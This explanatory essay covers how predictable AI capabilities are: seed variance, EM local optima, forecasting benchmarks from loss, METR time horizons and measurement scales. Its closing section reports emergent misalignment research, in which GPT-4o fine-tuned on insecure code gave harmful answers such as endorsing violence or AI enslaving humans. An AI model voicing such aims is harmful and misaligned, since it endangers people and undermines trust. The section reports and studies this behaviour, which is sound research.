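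No one knows whether frontier models have similar random differences. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model trained with ten seeds, and the abilities tested were elementary. Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, but as of 2025 they had not released the checkpoints. Models could already copy a list reliably at 160 million parameters, so the randomness in any one skill may disappear as models grow. But a harder skill could still depend on luck in a very large model as much as list copying does in a tiny one. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeated training runs of very large models.

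### Random starts in mixture models

Results depended on the starting point long before deep learning. Gaussian mixture models, which Karl Pearson studied in 1894, treat data as coming from several bell-shaped clusters and estimate where the clusters' centres are. The usual method, expectation–maximization (EM), starts from random centres. It repeatedly works out how likely each point is to belong to each cluster, then moves each centre to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities.

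Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, give an example with three equal clusters, two fairly close together and one far away. If one starting centre falls near the pair and two fall in the distant cluster, EM gets stuck with one centre covering the pair. This happens in two of every nine attempts when the starting centres are randomly chosen data points. They also proved that EM fails for more elaborate arrangements of M clusters with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a constant, even with unlimited data.

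Analysts deal with this by running the method many times and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. *Recombinator-k-means* (2019) reports a test of k-means, a related clustering method, in which 5.4% of 10,000 runs found a solution about as good as the true one. At that rate, about 54 restarts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Extra parameters can help here too. Xu, Hsu and Maleki (2018), in *Benefits of over-parameterization with EM*, studied two clusters whose relative sizes are known. If the analyst fixes the sizes at their true values, EM can settle on a wrong answer. If the analyst estimates the sizes as well, EM succeeds from almost any start, because the additional parameter lets it escape the wrong solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, proved more generally that when there are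 m widely separated clusters, a model with surplus components, on the order of m log m in total, finds the true clusters with high probability from a random start.

Therefore, neither all-or-nothing outcomes nor a success rate that rises with size distinguishes deep networks from earlier models. A practical difference is that researchers can recognize a bad mixture solution by comparing its likelihood, which EM is designed to increase, with that of a better solution. In the Qwen experiment, the training loss did not reveal the two groups of models, and only a test on multiple-choice questions did.

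## Forecasts of new abilities and surprises in frontier models

If abilities follow smoothly from scale, researchers should be able to predict them before training the larger model. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to existing results, because forecasters must choose the measure and the formula before they see the outcome. Forecasts of the average loss are usually accurate, but forecasts of particular abilities often fail. A failed forecast does not necessarily mean that the model changed abruptly, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different abilities, and a test score can depend on quantities that the loss leaves out.

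### From log-probability to accuracy

Rylan Schaeffer, the first author of the mirage paper, went on to study where the predictability gets lost. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The models had between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. For every question, the researchers measured how closely a model's score followed its training computation. They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's output into a mark:

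1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could have written.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if that share is the largest.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between log-probability and computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The second stage doesn't affect rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. The third stage cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and the fourth cut it further. Other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

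The damage comes from the wrong options, which enter the calculation at the third stage. In this invented example, the probability of the correct option doubles with every model:

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Share of correct option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 2% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 5% | 3% | 50% | Right |
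| Largest | 16% | 20% | 4% | 40% | Wrong |

A forecaster could perfectly predict the probability a model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice test and still get its score wrong, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. These tend to rise as models grow, presumably because larger models are better at identifying what sort of answer fits the question. If the question asks for a capital city, probability moves toward city names in general, including the wrong ones. But the probabilities of correct and wrong options rise together only loosely. At a given probability for the correct option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

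These results weaken some of the advice in the mirage paper, which recommended continuous metrics for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it recovered almost none of the lost predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether this is possible. They also argue that the fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. The fluctuations do not cancel out in the score on a single question, but the number of questions on which a wrong option is the most probable could still change smoothly. Gadre and colleagues, whose results they cite, found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks.

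### How often the curves hold

Those combined trends hide a lot of irregularity. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 separate tasks in Gadre's data. The law that forecasters hope for has the form

y = a·e^(cL) + b,

where L is the pretraining loss, y is the task score, and a, b and c are constants that the forecaster fits to smaller models. A law of this kind described 18 of the 46 tasks well, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, were too noisy to read, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Only a flat stretch followed by a steep rise resembles emergence in Wei's sense. Most kinds of unpredictability therefore have nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly.

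Some of the irregularity comes from the researchers' own choices, such as which text they use to measure a model's loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models fell on the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

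The trends also depended on how each study was set up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other ways. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, and a clearer one in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects. They expect that better methods may overcome some of these difficulties.

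Later work has found that forecasting is easier when models share the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size, training settings, network design or how they divide text into tokens. This supports the suspicion that Du's link between loss and ability holds only for models trained on similar text. The finding is less helpful for frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, because developers revise their training data from one generation to the next.

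### Predicting an ability that no model has yet

Extrapolation is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by fine-tuning models, which means training them a little further on examples of one task. They fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the ability appeared in weaker models than it did with prompting alone. When they used more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

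They describe the score with a flat line that bends upward at a loss of E:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

A is the slope after the bend and B is the score before it. They then model how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k·(log D)^α + C.

Suppose the bend comes at a loss of 2.10 with 6,400 fine-tuning examples, 2.05 with 1,600 and 2.00 with 400. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the bend by 0.05. Extending the pattern to six examples, about as many as fit comfortably in a prompt, puts the bend at 1.85. A forecaster would predict that the ability appears without fine-tuning once the pretraining loss reaches 1.85, which no available model has reached.

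Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already succeeded, including MMLU and the math word problems of GSM8K. They predicted the loss at each bend to within 0.1 of its true value. In the best cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. As with Du's threshold, a small error in the loss can mean a large error in computation. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, with 20 tokens per parameter, lowering the loss from 2.13 to 2.03 takes about nine times as much computation.

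This is the strongest evidence so far that an apparently sudden ability can be predictable. It also suggests that smaller models already have part of the ability, since a few hundred examples can bring it out. But the method requires someone to name the task in advance and collect examples of it. The researchers also knew that the ability would eventually appear in all four test cases, so these cases can't show how often the method would wrongly predict an ability that larger models never learn.

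Forecasters outside the leading companies can usually use only published test scores. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) used data on 34 models from ten developers to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The scores of five models released later fell within the 95% prediction interval. This is a weak success because the interval extends 16 points in each direction, running from 71% to 104% for a model that scores 80% on the software test.

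### The record of frontier models

The best-known forecasts for frontier models concern the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, times skilled programmers on software tasks and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original method, it fits the formula

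log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

for each system, where t is the time a task takes people and p is the chance that the system succeeds. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon in its original data grew smoothly, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The best models had reached about an hour by March 2025. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate. Extending the older trend from March 2025 would have given a forecast of about seven hours for November 2026.

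The forecast was wrong despite the smooth curve because the slope changed. Individual forecasters had trouble too. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, METR's estimate for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast than to her revised guess, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

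The trend is also more certain than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. In the suite METR introduced in January 2026, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

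### Smooth totals and surprising tasks

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result only 3% of the time.

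Nguyen and Fithian also found, across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, that repeated attempts by one system at one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if only task length mattered. Something other than length, such as a technique the system has or hasn't learned, must decide many of the outcomes.

Aggregate scores can therefore rise smoothly even when results on single tasks are surprising, just as loss can fall smoothly in the quantization model while individual skills appear abruptly. A forecaster can predict the next aggregate score without knowing which tasks will change. That may be enough for a company planning its budget, but someone worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast of that ability.

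Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose much faster. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two scores cannot establish that there was a sudden break in those 14 months, because steady growth could also produce the rise. If the odds of solving a problem had grown by a constant factor of about 1.6 every month, the score would have passed from 20% to 80% in under six months.

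### Progress that does not isolate scale

Neither record isolates the effect of size. METR's graph plots models by release date, and between releases developers changed the training data, training methods and tools as well as the amount of computation. METR also chooses the software that a model uses to run commands and edit files, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks.

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these changes. A model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to this training. Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and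 its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If size alone drove progress, there would be less reason for the gains to depend so closely on whether a computer can check the answer.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise attributes the rise from about 3-fold to 10-fold yearly growth to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computation and can no longer grow faster than the total. The November report still put the pace at about 10-fold.

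Scores can change while the network stays the same. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two settings that differ only in how much computation the model may use while answering. The higher setting raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same reinforcement learning and tools. Nobody has published such a series for frontier models.

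### How big a jump is

Calling one advance bigger than another requires a scale with equal units. Temperature has one, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no such scale. Lewis grants that a higher score usually means a better model, but denies that the size of the gap in scores measures how much better.

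The same record can look steady, explosive or exhausted. Take five imaginary models, each with four times the horizon of the one before, and apply METR's formula with b = 0.7:

| Model | Doublings since the first | Time horizon | Share of four-hour tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 minutes | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 64 hours | 94% |

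Progress is perfectly even when measured in doublings. When measured in hours, the last step is three times as large as all earlier progress combined, and when measured in tasks solved, progress peaked in the middle and is now slowing down. Lewis applies this to real models, noting that if capability rose in proportion to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (about 5 and 12 hours, by Cotra's figures) would be a greater advance than everything before Opus 4.5.

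Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen in something close to a straight line while time horizons have shot upward. Lewis considers the two graphs essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models and σ is an S-shaped curve. With α = 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those intervals come from the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the data about as well. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at whatever separates current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI.

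Doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same improvement in ability either. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger one. A leap in the early range of METR's graph is thus partly due to the tasks. Their correction changes the size of particular steps, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

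The lack of equal units rules out fewer claims than Lewis's pessimism might suggest. Stretching an axis can make a gentle slope steep, but it cannot turn a flat section into a rise or close a true gap in a curve. Du's plateau on MMLU would remain under any smooth relabelling of its vertical axis, but the claim that the climb after it was fast would not hold. A forecast can also prove wrong on any axis, because checking it only requires comparing the predicted and observed values.

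### Emergent misalignment

Every forecast discussed so far began with a task that someone had thought to test. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues came across a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. *Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about people, politics or AI.

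They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Another language model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed or encouraged something harmful. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The eight questions were ones that brought out the behaviour, and on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

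Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code alone was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also failed to produce it when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. The assistant's words were nearly identical in the two insecure datasets, and only the implied purpose differed. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code and applied it in other contexts.

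"Emergent" here means only that nobody trained for the behaviour, and does not refer to model size. GPT-4o mini showed very little of the effect in the original experiments, which might have suggested a size threshold. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on bad medical advice and similar data, and found the effect in a network with only 0.5 billion parameters. Whether a small model appears to lack a behaviour can depend on the data researchers fine-tune it on.

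Earlier statistical models have a partial counterpart, because retraining any model with shared parameters can change its predictions in places nobody intended. Take the parabola w·φ(x) with features (1, x, x²), and use one step of gradient descent to correct its prediction at x = 2. The prediction at any other x changes in proportion to φ(x)·φ(2), which is 1 + 2x + 4x²:

| Point | Change for every unit of correction at x = 2 |
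|---|---|
| x = −2 | 0.62 |
| x = 0 | 0.05 |
| x = 2 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 2.05 |

The prediction at x = 3 moves twice as far as the one the analyst meant to correct. Small neural networks have long had a more severe form of this problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network one set of addition facts and then another, and training on the second set erased what the network had learned from the first.

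In a fixed-feature model, however, the side effects follow a notion of similarity that a person chose, so an analyst can work them out before retraining. An n-gram model trained on the insecure code would change only its counts for strings in that code, and its continuation of a question about ruling the world would barely change. GPT-4o's answers changed because training had given it internal features that connect careless or hostile code with careless or hostile advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later reported evidence of such a connection. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model misbehaved. The OpenAI researchers could measure that feature once they knew what to look for, but Betley and colleagues had discovered the behaviour by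 questioning a model they had already trained.
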